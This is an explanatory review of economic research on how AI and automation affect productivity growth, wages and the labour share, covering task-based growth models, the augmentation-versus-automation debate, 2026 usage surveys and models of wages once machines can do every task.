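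productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's rate of improvement)

The baseline is people's own improvement at their tasks, plus everything else that raises productivity, such as better-quality products. To estimate it, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they used Deep Research, an AI tool from OpenAI. It listed tasks that had existed since 1950 and that people could in principle do, such as fitting windscreens in a car factory, and estimated how far each one was automated in each decade. On average, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. They took over about 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year.

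With σ at 0.3, that pace of automation should by itself have raised labour-augmenting productivity by about 2.4 per cent a year, as people concentrated on fewer tasks. The actual rise was 2.3 per cent, which leaves a baseline of about −0.1 per cent. Total factor productivity still grew by 1.2 per cent a year, and since capital's share of income averaged 35 per cent, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people. The gap was at least 3 points in every industry studied, and 9.5 points in computer manufacturing.

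A baseline of zero sounds harsh on humanity. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better today's graduates would be than those of 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer, and answer that they are probably not much better. (Official productivity figures already allow for people having spent longer in school.)

These are minimum estimates of the gap, and they depend on an assumption about which tasks machines take over first. Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks people still do. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that things people find hard, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, while walking and seeing are hard for them. A task that people find hard takes many hours, so it is expensive and a good candidate for automation. This is plausible as an average,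 but nobody has measured it.

Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast since 1950 but had never taken over another task. The machines' work would have become so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero, instead of rising to 42 per cent. Further improvement would then have made little difference, as in the two-task economy. US private business would have lost 87 per cent of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023, and farming would have lost 28 per cent. The calculation assumes that inventors would have kept improving the old machines at the same rate with no new tasks to use them for, which seems unlikely.

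The results depend heavily on the AI tool's estimates. If automation was half as fast, the gap between machines and people in private business shrinks from 3.6 points to 0.1, and almost all productivity growth comes from the baseline. The choice of σ matters less, but lost growth still ranges from 57 per cent when σ is 0.1 to 134 per cent when it is 0.5, at which point productivity would have fallen. Jones and Tonetti call their measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it many times to check that it is consistent. Until they do, the 87 per cent is best treated as conditional on the tool having dated automation correctly.

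### What would unlimited software be worth?

Jones and Tonetti then ask how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of total spending. With σ below 1,

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

In the two-task economy, s is a half and σ is 0.5, so output doubles from 100 to 200. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited free software would add 2 per cent to output if σ is 0.5, and about 0.9 per cent if σ is 0.3.

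They also consider cognitive work, meaning anything a person could do remotely with a computer, which they put at a third of the economy. Infinite productivity in this work would raise output by about 19 per cent at their preferred σ of 0.3, raise it by 50 per cent at 0.5, and more than triple it at 0.75. If σ is 0.3, even infinite productivity in 95 per cent of the economy would multiply output by only 3.6.

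The history of computing gives some support to these small numbers. Desktop computers today have about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Jones notes that a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion very quickly.

The formula leaves out some things that could matter a great deal. It holds the list of tasks fixed, so it doesn't allow for free software taking over work that people now do by other means. It also gives the effect at a single moment, so it excludes any inventions that might result from a third of the economy working at infinite speed.

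### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti built a model that allows for new inventions, in which automation also speeds up research. More output pays for more research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, which raises output again.

In the first simulation, machines improve as they have across American private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2.0 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075, and by 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than if growth had stayed constant. In the second simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in computer manufacturing. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. No real economy can have infinite income, so this is best read as growth becoming faster than the model can describe.

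Each simulation was run under different assumptions about the last few tasks. If people always have to do 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to half a per cent a year, the rate at which people are assumed to improve. In the slow simulation, however, it would take about 75 years before anyone could tell from growth figures which assumption was right.

The number Φ (phi) measures how strongly growth feeds on itself when the human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, and otherwise settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the population growth rate if Φ is below 1. Φ is 2.06 in the fast simulation and 0.95 in the slow one. With the population growing by 1 per cent a year, even the slow economy eventually approaches growth of 19 per cent a year, though this takes a very long time. If Φ were 0.90, the long-run rate would be 9 per cent. The data are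 not precise enough to distinguish 0.90 from 0.95, so the slow simulation is a better guide to the next few decades than to the long-run growth rate.

The results have changed as Jones and Tonetti revised the work. In their January 2026 draft, machines improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3. At a seminar in February, summarised by Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*, they expected explosive growth only after a delay of about 75 years. The figures above come from their March version. Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth in both simulations. In the fast one, the last growth rate marked on the curve is 13 per cent, up from just under 10, and growth keeps rising afterwards. Bayesian Investor's July blog post, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives the same 13 per cent for 2040 and a σ of 0.2. A lower σ makes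 weak links more restrictive, so other parts of the calibration have presumably changed too.

### Growth economists and AI optimists

Many AI researchers and executives expect much faster growth than this, within decades or even years. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes the disagreement largely to weak links. Coey contrasts those expectations with an early result from Jones and Tonetti in which AI makes output 4 per cent higher by 2040.

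The two sides disagree more about forecasts than about theory. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, but thinks Jones and Tonetti's own model would produce that figure if machines took over the remaining human tasks soon enough. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some work for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at any of these tasks that growth requires. On this view, general-purpose AI would itself do the work that lacks workers, first on computers and then in robots.

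If that happened, other inputs would become scarce. Conversable Economist points out that AI cannot create land or natural resources, and that organisations and politics change slowly. Bayesian Investor agrees that limits such as energy would remain. Whether the scarce input is electricians or electricity may not matter much for growth, but it matters a great deal for pay, because in the two-task economy nearly all the income goes to whoever supplies the scarce task. If that is the owner of a power station, workers no longer benefit from being the weak link.

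Bayesian Investor's evidence for a short timetable includes a graph from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing rapid growth in the length of task that AI can complete. Bayesian Investor sees roughly the same pattern in other tests of cognitive work and claims that it extends to physical tasks. The claim about physical tasks is the least certain, and much of the work that people may keep longest is physical. Jones cites self-driving cars as a warning, since they are still spreading more than twenty years after driverless vehicles competed in a 2005 race organised by DARPA, the American military research agency. A single slow technology is also limited evidence, particularly if the software that held it back has since improved.

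Optimists can also object that researchers will work on whatever is holding the economy back. A scarce task is expensive, so anyone who automates it could earn a lot. Jones and Tonetti's simulations allow for this only in part. High wages lead firms to automate more, but a new idea improves machines by the same percentage in every task, so researchers can't target a particular bottleneck. If they could, the acceleration would probably come sooner.

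*Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models an economy in which data improves machines at their current tasks and lets them take over new ones. In this model, when tasks are complements, automation keeps spreading, which outweighs the Baumol effect and raises capital's share of income. But the last tasks are automated slowly, because the share left to people shrinks as a power law. For example, if that share is 20 per cent in year 10 and halves each time the number of years doubles, it reaches 10 per cent in year 20 and 5 per cent in year 40. Growth still eventually becomes explosive if the economy can keep adding capital.

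The age of the data is also in dispute. Jones and Tonetti's series end between 2017 and 2023, before recent AI could have had much effect on them. Bayesian Investor argues that AI crossed a threshold about a decade ago, when systems began to apply what they learned on one task to another, so older trends in automation are a poor guide. Economists reply that electricity, engines, computers and the internet also looked like breaks with the past, yet American income per person has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Jones suggests that growth would have slowed without these inventions. If so, the steady 2 per cent does not show that a large invention makes no difference.

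The fast simulation was meant to cover a break with the past. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, whereas output per hour in American business rose by 2.1 per cent in the latest year. The American economy is not on that path so far, though growth could still accelerate later.

Finally, σ itself may rise as firms reorganise. Estimates of it come from workplaces designed around people, where, for example, a robot has to hand the parcel to a human loader. Imas describes "dark warehouses" abroad that were designed for machines from the start and run around the clock with very few people. Gans's *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* shows how automation can also change the boundaries between jobs, splitting some and widening others. Such changes may remove today's bottlenecks. Jones replies that they take time, and that electricity and computers took about fifty years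 to transform the economy.

A higher σ would be good for growth but not necessarily for workers. Suppose reorganisation raised σ in the two-task economy from 0.5 to 2. With machine output at 400, total output would be 225 instead of 160, but the wage would be 0.75 instead of 1.28, and the labour share would be 33 per cent instead of 80. Workers would be better off with the higher σ only if machine output passed about 4,400, eleven times the level in this example.

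## Replacing people or augmenting them

Whether people keep the scarce tasks depends partly on which machines companies choose to build. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of intelligence that a machine passes if its answers to questions are indistinguishable from a person's. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) argues that this test gave AI researchers the wrong goal. He would rather they aimed for augmentation, building machines that let people do things they could not do before.

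### The Turing Trap

Brynjolfsson starts with what researchers want. The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote that real human-level AI could automate most of the tasks people do for pay. He called this "strong AI", in contrast to the "weak AI" that helps people, and Brynjolfsson finds it unsurprising that strong AI attracted more talent. Imitating people is also a convenient research goal, because a task people already do must have a solution.

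A machine that does a person's work is a substitute for that person, so it tends to lower their pay. It also weakens their bargaining position. A technician who alone knows how to keep a plant running can demand good pay and a say in decisions, and the employer cannot buy that knowledge separately from the technician. Once software contains the same knowledge, a company can own and copy it.

Workers who have lost economic power are trapped because they tend to lose political power too, and so cannot change course. A fully automated economy could still share its output widely, but people living on transfers could do little to stop the owners from cutting those transfers later. Brynjolfsson compares this with free trade, where economists proposed that the winners compensate the losers, but the winners went back on the deal as they gained power.

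Managers and governments, like researchers, tend to favour replacing people over augmenting them. Using a machine for one existing task is easier to plan and test than redesigning a business. In the United States in 2021, the top federal tax rate was 37 per cent on wages and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains. Brynjolfsson imagines two ventures that each make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand employees and one with none, and notes that the second generates far less tax. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since those thousand people would probably work and pay tax elsewhere. A firm's choice depends on whether tax adds more to the cost of a worker than to the cost of a machine, and Brynjolfsson cites research finding that it does.

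The argument is weakest in its step from imitating people to replacing them. Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock examined 950 occupations and found none in which machine learning could do every task. Brynjolfsson uses this finding to show that automating whole jobs is hard, but it also means that a machine that imitates people at one task often leaves them with other tasks, and may make those tasks more valuable.

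Machines that imitate a human ability can help people who lack it. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, describe food couriers in China, who often have to phone customers to get into their buildings. Couriers with hearing impairments completed fewer orders and got worse reviews. In 2024 one platform added software that turns these couriers' text into speech and customers' speech into text. The gap in reviews closed, and the couriers with hearing impairments began to outperform other couriers. The software copies human abilities, yet it made these couriers' other skills more useful.

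### The historical case for augmentation

Brynjolfsson claims that augmentation has mattered far more than automation for most of the past two centuries. He points out that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820, and that an employer will pay more for a worker with a bulldozer than for one with a shovel. Jet engines let each pilot carry many more passengers, but demand for flights grew so much that the number of pilots still rose. About 60 per cent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

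The wage figures cannot separate the two kinds of technology, because a bulldozer also replaces a crew of people with shovels. Brynjolfsson's thought experiment about ancient Greece is more persuasive. If machines had automated all the work of that time, the Greeks would have had unlimited clay pots and horse-drawn carts, but no modern medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. But workers benefit only if people are needed to produce the new goods, which the thought experiment does not guarantee.

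The labour share offers better evidence, because automation alone would keep lowering it. Acemoglu and colleagues note that it rose in the United States over the first eight decades of the twentieth century and fell only afterwards. In 2020 it was 60.5 per cent in North America and 43.4 per cent in North Africa, although North America is more automated. Countries differ in many other ways, but these figures are hard to explain if machines only take work away. Acemoglu and colleagues mainly credit new tasks that required new expertise.

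New tasks did not always go to the people who had lost their old ones. Between 1940 and 1980, new kinds of work appeared in roughly the same parts of the American economy as existing jobs, including factories and offices. After 1980, they appeared mostly in professional, technical and managerial jobs, which often required more education than displaced factory workers and clerks had.

### One worker's substitute is another's complement

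Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023), in *The Turing Transformation*, accept that AI researchers mostly try to copy human abilities, but deny that this is necessarily bad for workers. They argue that automating a rare ability can open well-paid work to people who lack it.

In their model, a product needs two tasks in equal amounts. Few people can do the first well, but anyone can do the second. Firms give both tasks to the same skilled person, because dividing a job between two people makes each less productive. Everyone else works elsewhere for lower pay. When AI takes over the first task, firms can hire anyone for the second.

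They apply this to taxis. Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass a test on "the Knowledge", the city's complicated street map, and most study for three or four years. Suppose ten drivers have the Knowledge and, to fit the model, each spends half the day working out routes and half driving. Forty other people can drive but don't know the way. Each expert takes $200 a day in fares and keeps all of it, while the other forty each earn $120 a day in different jobs.

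Navigation software now works out the routes, so each driver can drive all day. That would double fares to $400, but suppose the software and driver work together less smoothly than one expert did, which cuts fares by a quarter, to $300. After paying $120 a day for the software, any driver makes $180.

| | Pay of the ten experts | Pay of the other forty |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software | $200 | $120, in other jobs |
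| With the software, same fares | $180 | $180 |
| With the software, fares a fifth lower | $120 | $120 |

If fares stay the same, each expert loses $20 a day and each newcomer gains $60. The fifty people's combined pay rises from $6,800 to $9,000, an example of a Turing Transformation. If everyone in the city already had the Knowledge, the same software would cut their pay from $200 to $180 and benefit no newcomers, which is the Turing Trap. Even the threat of adopting it could lower the experts' pay, because employers would have an alternative to them.

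The bottom row drops the model's assumption of a fixed price. Fifty drivers with software supply seven and a half times as many rides as the ten experts did, so fares would probably fall. If fares fall by just a fifth, the newcomers earn no more than in their old jobs, the experts lose 40 per cent, and the gains go to passengers and the software company. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb acknowledge that the owners of AI might capture the value.

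In the United States, ride-hailing apps combined navigation with dispatch and let almost anyone with a car compete with taxi drivers. Survey counts in Acemoglu and colleagues show that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose from 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, an increase of 170 per cent (their main text gives about 60 per cent, which does not match). Over the same period, drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the economy-wide average. The drivers' average includes newcomers, so it doesn't show how much experienced drivers lost. The newcomers presumably preferred the work to their alternatives. They may not have it for long, since self-driving taxis are now spreading in American cities and automate driving, the one task the apps left to people.

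Agrawal and colleagues also give examples of the reverse. Computers and the internet did things no person could, so by Brynjolfsson's standard they were augmentation. Yet they widened pay gaps, because highly educated workers could use them best. AI may narrow some of these gaps. In one call centre, AI suggested replies to workers as they spoke to customers. The newest and least productive workers improved substantially, while the best gained little or nothing.

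TechInformed's *OpenAI finds users venturing beyond their job roles with ChatGPT* reports that people now use ChatGPT to attempt work outside their own jobs, but OpenAI cautions that specialists are still critical for judgement and review.

### Two hard cases

Suppose ten electricians get an electric cable stripper that lets each of them install twice as much cable. The tool seems to augment them, because nobody has lost a task. But if builders want no more cable than before, five electricians can now do all the work. A robot that installed half the cable by itself would also leave work for five, and most people would call that automation. If builders wanted twice as much cable, all ten electricians would stay busy with either the stripper or the robot.

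A tool can also remove a task and make the rest of the job more valuable. American patent examiners use software called More Like This to find earlier inventions similar to the one in an application. A search that could take a full day now takes far less time. If searching and judging used to take a day each, an examiner could now spend both days judging one application, or judge two. Spending longer on each application makes more use of the examiner's expertise, while judging twice as many could mean the office needs half as many examiners. Acemoglu and colleagues tentatively count the tool as good for workers, provided it does more than speed up existing tasks.

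They also compare an app that guides cleaners through their work with the app Amazon uses to hire, monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. The cleaners' app was developed with a social enterprise that employs people with disabilities. They suspect that the two apps use much the same technology and differ in their designers' intentions. But they concede that employers might eventually find it more profitable to use the cleaners' app for surveillance too, so its designers' intentions are weak evidence of how it will affect cleaners.

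Better evidence would come from how a group's pay and employment change relative to those of similar workers who don't have the tool. If both rise, demand for the group's work has increased and the tool has augmented those workers, whatever its designers intended. If employment rises but pay falls, as with taxi drivers, the tool has probably opened the work to more people. If both fall, it has probably replaced people. If pay rises but employment falls, fewer people may be able to do what remains of the job. Researchers would also need to follow the same individuals over time, because newcomers change a group's average pay.

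### Can governments steer AI?

Acemoglu and colleagues want governments to encourage "pro-worker" AI, which they define as AI that makes human expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They add "expertise-leveling" technology to the four kinds described in *Tasks at work*. This technology lets less expert workers do a task that used to require experts. For example, a fingertip oximeter lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a blood test. They regard only technology that creates new tasks as unambiguously pro-worker.

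Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three tools for aircraft mechanics. The first gives such detailed instructions that untrained people can do the job, which destroys the value of the mechanics' training. The second helps trained mechanics diagnose harder faults, but also lets novices compete with veterans. The third teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. It harms no existing workers because almost nobody does that work yet, but Acemoglu and colleagues admit that such cases are rare.

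Acemoglu and colleagues also explain why firms might automate too much. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because their employer depends on them. Suppose a worker produces $50 of output an hour, earns $40 and could produce and earn $25 in another job. A machine can do the same work for $30 an hour. The firm buys it because its profit rises from $10 to $20 an hour. But society spends $30 on the machine to free a worker whose time is worth $25 elsewhere, so it is $5 an hour worse off. They cite evidence that firms target such well-paid tasks. They also blame the business models of large AI companies and the field's fixation on AGI for excessive automation.

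They propose nine kinds of policy. American governments provide 43 per cent of health care spending and 92 per cent of school spending, so they could favour tools that support nurses and teachers. They could also tax labour and machines equally, fund research into AI that works well with people, enforce competition law, give workers a voice in how employers use AI, and protect workers' expertise from being copied without payment. Looser licensing rules would let nurses, for example, use AI to do some of the work now reserved for doctors.

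Gans, in *WTF is pro worker AI*, objects that the definition of pro-worker AI nearly contradicts itself. Expertise commands high pay because it is scarce, and a tool that gives more people the same abilities makes it less scarce. Mass schooling likewise eroded the premium that people who could read once earned, but nobody calls schooling bad for workers. The argument seems right, and it shows that a policy can help workers as a whole while harming those who already have the skill.

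Gans also doubts that anyone can predict a tool's effects. An AI teaching aid might make good teachers more valuable, or it might let many more people teach. He wants economists to start by identifying what the market misprices, as they did with pollution. Automation aimed at cutting well-paid workers' share of profits is plausibly one such market failure, but Gans sees no clear link between failures of this kind and the proposed policies.

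Brynjolfsson largely agrees about prediction. He thinks officials probably can't define in advance which innovations augment people, since most innovations both augment and replace them, so he prefers broad incentives that work like a carbon tax. Taxing labour and machines equally wouldn't require officials to make that forecast. They would have to make it when buying AI for schools, though a government could try a tool in some schools and watch teachers' pay and hiring before buying more. A subsidy for augmentation would be harder to defend, because it would reward companies for relabelling their products.

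Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI is better suited to assisting experts than to replacing them, because an automated system must be nearly flawless while an assistant can be useful despite its mistakes. This argument weakens as AI becomes more reliable and people delegate more to it.

### Delegation and assistance in 2026

Anthropic divides conversations with its AI model, Claude, into automation, in which the user hands over a task, and augmentation, in which the user and the AI work on it together. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) gives "translate this into French" as an example of automation and "let's write this report together" as an example of augmentation. On Claude's website, augmentation made up 57 per cent of use in January 2025 but fell below automation later that year. By November it was back at 52 per cent, against 45 per cent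 for automation, according to Anthropic. It reached 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*.

Those figures suggest a stable balance, but they cover only chats with Claude. Anthropic found that automation dominated when businesses connected their own software to the model, although PPC Land reports that automation there had fallen sharply by February. People also delegate more in Claude Code, where the AI can work alone for long periods. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post contained a single human prompt. As work moves to such tools, people could delegate far more without any change in the figures for chat.

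Anthropic's staff may be an extreme case. By August 2026, the AI agents that staff used interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked, according to *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026). Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Surveys of firms give a more cautious picture. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) found that 66 per cent of American firms used AI to augment tasks, while only 2 per cent reported cutting jobs because of it. The 66 per cent figure covers only firms that reported some effect on workers' tasks, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*. Employment tended to decline at firms that built AI into their business functions. Once Bonney and colleagues accounted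 for this, they found no link between declining employment and workers' own use of AI for particular tasks.

Estimates of how many people use AI at work vary widely. A Federal Reserve comparison (2026) includes one survey in which 18 per cent of firms use AI and another in which 78 per cent of the labour force works at a firm that does. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, surveyed workers directly and call adoption "widespread but shallow". More than 80 per cent of occupations have at least a fifth of their workers using AI, but only 40 per cent have at least half, according to the St. Louis Fed's column of the same title (2026). Bick and colleagues also warn that studies of chat logs often sort conversations into generic activities shared by many occupations, which makes it hard to tell whose work AI is doing.

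Even a perfect record of conversations with AI would not show how AI affects pay. A translator who works through every sentence with AI counts as augmented, but could lose work for the same reason as the electricians. A café owner who has AI design a poster counts as automating, but displaces nobody if the owner would never have hired a designer.

Asking users about their prospects doesn't solve the problem. Anthropic linked usage data to a survey of about 9,700 Claude users and found that those who delegated most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay. But the survey measured expectations rather than earnings, and people who like AI may delegate more. The sample was also unrepresentative, since about 30 per cent of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4 per cent of American workers, and only 12 per cent were women.

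Conversation logs also don't show the people firms decide not to hire. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but less hiring. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that junior posts made up a smaller share of technical hiring, while hiring managers placed more weight on judgement and autonomy. AI may therefore be raising demand for experienced staff while lowering it for beginners. But at a growing company, junior posts can fall as a share of hiring without falling in number, and the share doesn't measure what either group earns.

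## When machines can do every task

Better machines can raise the pay of people who do the tasks that machines can't. That effect ends when no such tasks are left. Ricardo thought in 1821 that there would then be no demand for labour. Later economists who modelled this case found that people could keep working, but disagree about what the work would pay.

### Hanson's two phases

In *Economic growth given machine intelligence* (2001), the economist Robin Hanson tried to reconcile the fact that machines had mostly raised wages so far with many computer scientists' expectation that they would eventually replace human labour. In his model, a computer replaces the person who did a job but raises the value of the jobs that people still do, as the sorting robots did for the parcel loaders. As computers get cheaper, they take over one job after another, starting with those in which people have the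 smallest advantage.

At first this is good for workers, because output per person grows faster than their share of it shrinks.

Once computers do most jobs, their price has more effect on wages, because an employer will pay a person no more than it would cost to have a computer do the same job. If there is a limit to how much better people are than computers at the last few jobs, wages eventually fall almost as fast as computer prices. Hanson assumes that computer prices halve every two years. Wages falling at that rate would lose 97 per cent of their value in a decade.

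The economy meanwhile grows much faster, because the number of machine workers can rise as quickly as demand for them. With numbers that Hanson considers conservative, growth rises from 4.3 to 45 per cent a year, so output doubles every 18 months instead of every 16 years.

He also cited his own projection from historical trends that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Nothing like that has happened, but he had warned that the date was very uncertain, and the two phases don't depend on it.

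### Restrepo's two premises

The fullest recent treatment is Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025). The first of its two starting premises is that developers eventually work out how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing power, or compute, which is how Restrepo defines AGI. This is a claim about what is feasible, and some work might still take too much compute to be worth automating. The premise includes physical work, on the assumption that computers can control whatever machinery it needs.

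The second premise is that compute grows without limit. Restrepo estimates that the world's computers together could perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second in 1980, 10¹⁸ in 2007 and 10²¹ recently. He cites an estimate that the total could one day reach 10⁵⁴.

He then divides work into two kinds. For output to keep growing, bottleneck work must expand or become ever more expensive. His examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and advancing science. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level while the rest of the economy grows, without becoming ever more expensive. He suggests crafts, hospitality, design, customer support and the work of academic economists as examples.

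Restrepo's bottlenecks include some gross substitutes as well as gross complements, so his terms don't match that distinction exactly. Seth Benzell equates the two in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast episode in which he and fellow economist Andrey Fradkin discuss the paper. Suppose σ between tasks is 2 and the amount of one kind of work stays fixed. Its price still rises without limit as output grows, though more slowly than it would with a lower σ, so the work is still a bottleneck. Work is supplementary only if people can get richer forever without paying ever more for it.

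Restrepo proves that machines end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one kind, the price of their work would rise without limit as the rest of the economy grew, because the number of people is limited. The amount of compute needed to do the same work is fixed, so people's work would eventually cost more than the compute, and employers would automate it.

### From multiplying to adding

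While some bottleneck work still needs people, compute and labour make each other more valuable. Once machines can do all of it, their contributions simply add up. The economy with two complementary tasks shows the change. It has a hundred workers, and now a unit of compute can do as much as one worker in any task that machines are able to do:

| Units of compute | What machines can do | Output | Wage | Labour share |
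|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 300 | Task 1 | 150 | 1.125 | 75% |
| 300 | Both tasks | 200 | 0.50 | 25% |
| 9,900 | Task 1 | 198 | 1.96 | 99% |
| 9,900 | Both tasks | 5,000 | 0.50 | 1% |

With 300 units of compute and only task 1 automated, the hundred workers on task 2 limit output, so their wages are high. When machines can also do task 2, compute and workers become interchangeable, and the economy splits the combined 400 units evenly between the tasks. Output rises by 50, but workers' income falls by 62.5 while the income of compute owners rises by 112.5.

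The wage falls further when there is more compute. With 9,900 units, it drops from 1.96 to 0.50 while output rises from 198 to 5,000. Workers had been earning nearly all the income because the supply of labour was the only limit on growth, and it no longer is once machines can do every task.

The wage of 0.50 is also what these workers would earn if there were no machines at all. They have lost everything they gained from the first stage of automation, but they have not fallen below where they started. (Restrepo argues that total wages can't fall below the level before AGI if compute and labour are the only scarce inputs.)

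If all work is bottleneck work, output always ends up in the same form:

output = A × (compute + the compute needed to replace everyone's work)

A is what one more unit of compute adds to output, which is a half in this economy. It follows that

wage = A × the compute needed to replace that worker

A person who does an hour of work frees some compute for another use, and in a competitive market the pay equals what that compute would have produced. Of the tasks they can do, people therefore earn the most from the one that would take a machine the most compute. Wages stay above zero because compute is never free, but they stop growing because more compute no longer makes anyone's work scarcer.

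This ceiling also applies to wages for supplementary work. Employers leave such work to people only if that is cheaper than automating it, so it pays less than the compute that could replace them would cost. According to Restrepo, this is because enough people already do the work to keep it cheap. A hotel receptionist, for example, may keep the same job for decades without sharing in economic growth.

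In Restrepo's model, output grows as fast as compute. If AI also does scientific research, output grows faster than compute, because better knowledge makes every unit of compute more productive. Growth doesn't explode as it does in Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, partly because Restrepo takes the growth of compute as given instead of letting a richer economy build more of it.

As compute grows and total pay stops rising, the labour share tends to zero. How soon that matters depends partly on how much compute it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second. Eight billion brains would then perform about 10²⁶ to 10²⁸, at least 80,000 times the 10²¹ he gives for all computers. If replacing a person took as much compute as a brain performs, human work would still make up nearly all of the combined total today, and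 compute would have to double 16 to 23 times to match all human brains. *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs* (Lichtenberg 2026) gives 10¹⁸ for all brains combined, which would make human work negligible already, but that is Restrepo's upper estimate for a single brain. The comparison is crude because software might do a person's job with far less computing than a brain uses.

Fradkin doubts that economists can learn much about the next hundred years from results about the infinite future. Benzell thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that the labour share will fall a long way within a century of AGI, from about 60 per cent to perhaps 5, 10 or 20. But he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that it falls below 1 per cent.

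### A gradual or a sudden change

The path to this outcome depends on whether compute or the knowledge of how to use it is scarce. To see why, suppose machines now need four units of compute to match one worker at task 2, but still need only one unit at task 1.

If developers know how to automate both tasks from the start, the wage never falls. It stays at 0.50 until compute reaches 100 units, because until then people still do some of task 1 alongside the machines. Then everyone works on task 2, and the wage rises to 0.89 as compute grows to 200 units. Beyond 200 units, it is worth using some compute for task 2, and the wage stays at 0.89 however much more compute is added.

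If nobody knows how to automate task 2, the wage keeps rising past 0.89, to 1.125 at 300 units and 1.96 at 9,900. When someone finds a method, the wage drops to 0.89, the same wage as on the gradual path. That is a pay cut of 21 per cent if it happens at 300 units and 55 per cent if it happens at 9,900.

In a real economy with many skills, Restrepo expects some losses even on the gradual path. A group's pay falls for a while as its members leave a task that machines are taking over, then recovers once they have all moved to other work. Total wages keep rising throughout. On the sudden path, firms adopt each new method immediately. People doing work that machines can't yet do earn large temporary premiums, and each group takes a pay cut when machines become able to do the last of its tasks.

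Lichtenberg sees signs of the sudden path in American construction, where people who build data centres earn about $81,800 a year, roughly 32 per cent more than those on other projects. The model predicts such a premium for scarce workers, but any building boom would raise builders' pay. In his conference slides, *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo suggests that the change could be smoother if the most valuable uses of AI, such as research, at first take up so much compute that little is left for automating everything else.

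### Can comparative advantage protect wages?

Ricardo's theory of trade suggests a more hopeful view than his letter about machinery. Even a country that is worse than its neighbour at making everything can gain by specialising, because the neighbour's time is better spent on the goods where its advantage is largest. The same reasoning should apply to AI. However capable it becomes, there will always be something worth leaving to people, because compute used to answer a hotel's telephone can't also be used to design drugs.

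The harder version of task 2 shows how people can gain from machines. In this version, a person is as good as a unit of compute at task 1 and four times as good at task 2. People specialise in task 2 and earn 0.89, compared with 0.50 if there were no machines. But this gain comes only once, and a hundred times as much compute would still leave the wage at 0.89.

In his slides, Restrepo explains what is wrong with the stronger claim that AI and people will each keep their own work. Suppose AI made all the bread and people made all the wine. As compute grew, there would be more bread every year and the same amount of wine. Wine would become so expensive that AI would start making it too. The price of wine would then depend on how much less bread the machines could make for each extra bottle, and human winemakers would have to accept that price.

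He adds in his paper that Ricardo never ruled this out. In Ricardo's original example with two countries and two goods, at least one country specialises, but a large country may make both goods and set their relative price. AI with abundant compute corresponds to the large country.

Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a wage that is enough to live on. It implies that people who trade with AI do at least as well as they would by themselves, provided they would still have the land, energy and materials to produce things. Benzell thinks Restrepo's model assumes they always would, as if there were always a forest where anyone could cut wood for a knife. People might not have these resources if a powerful AI needed them first.

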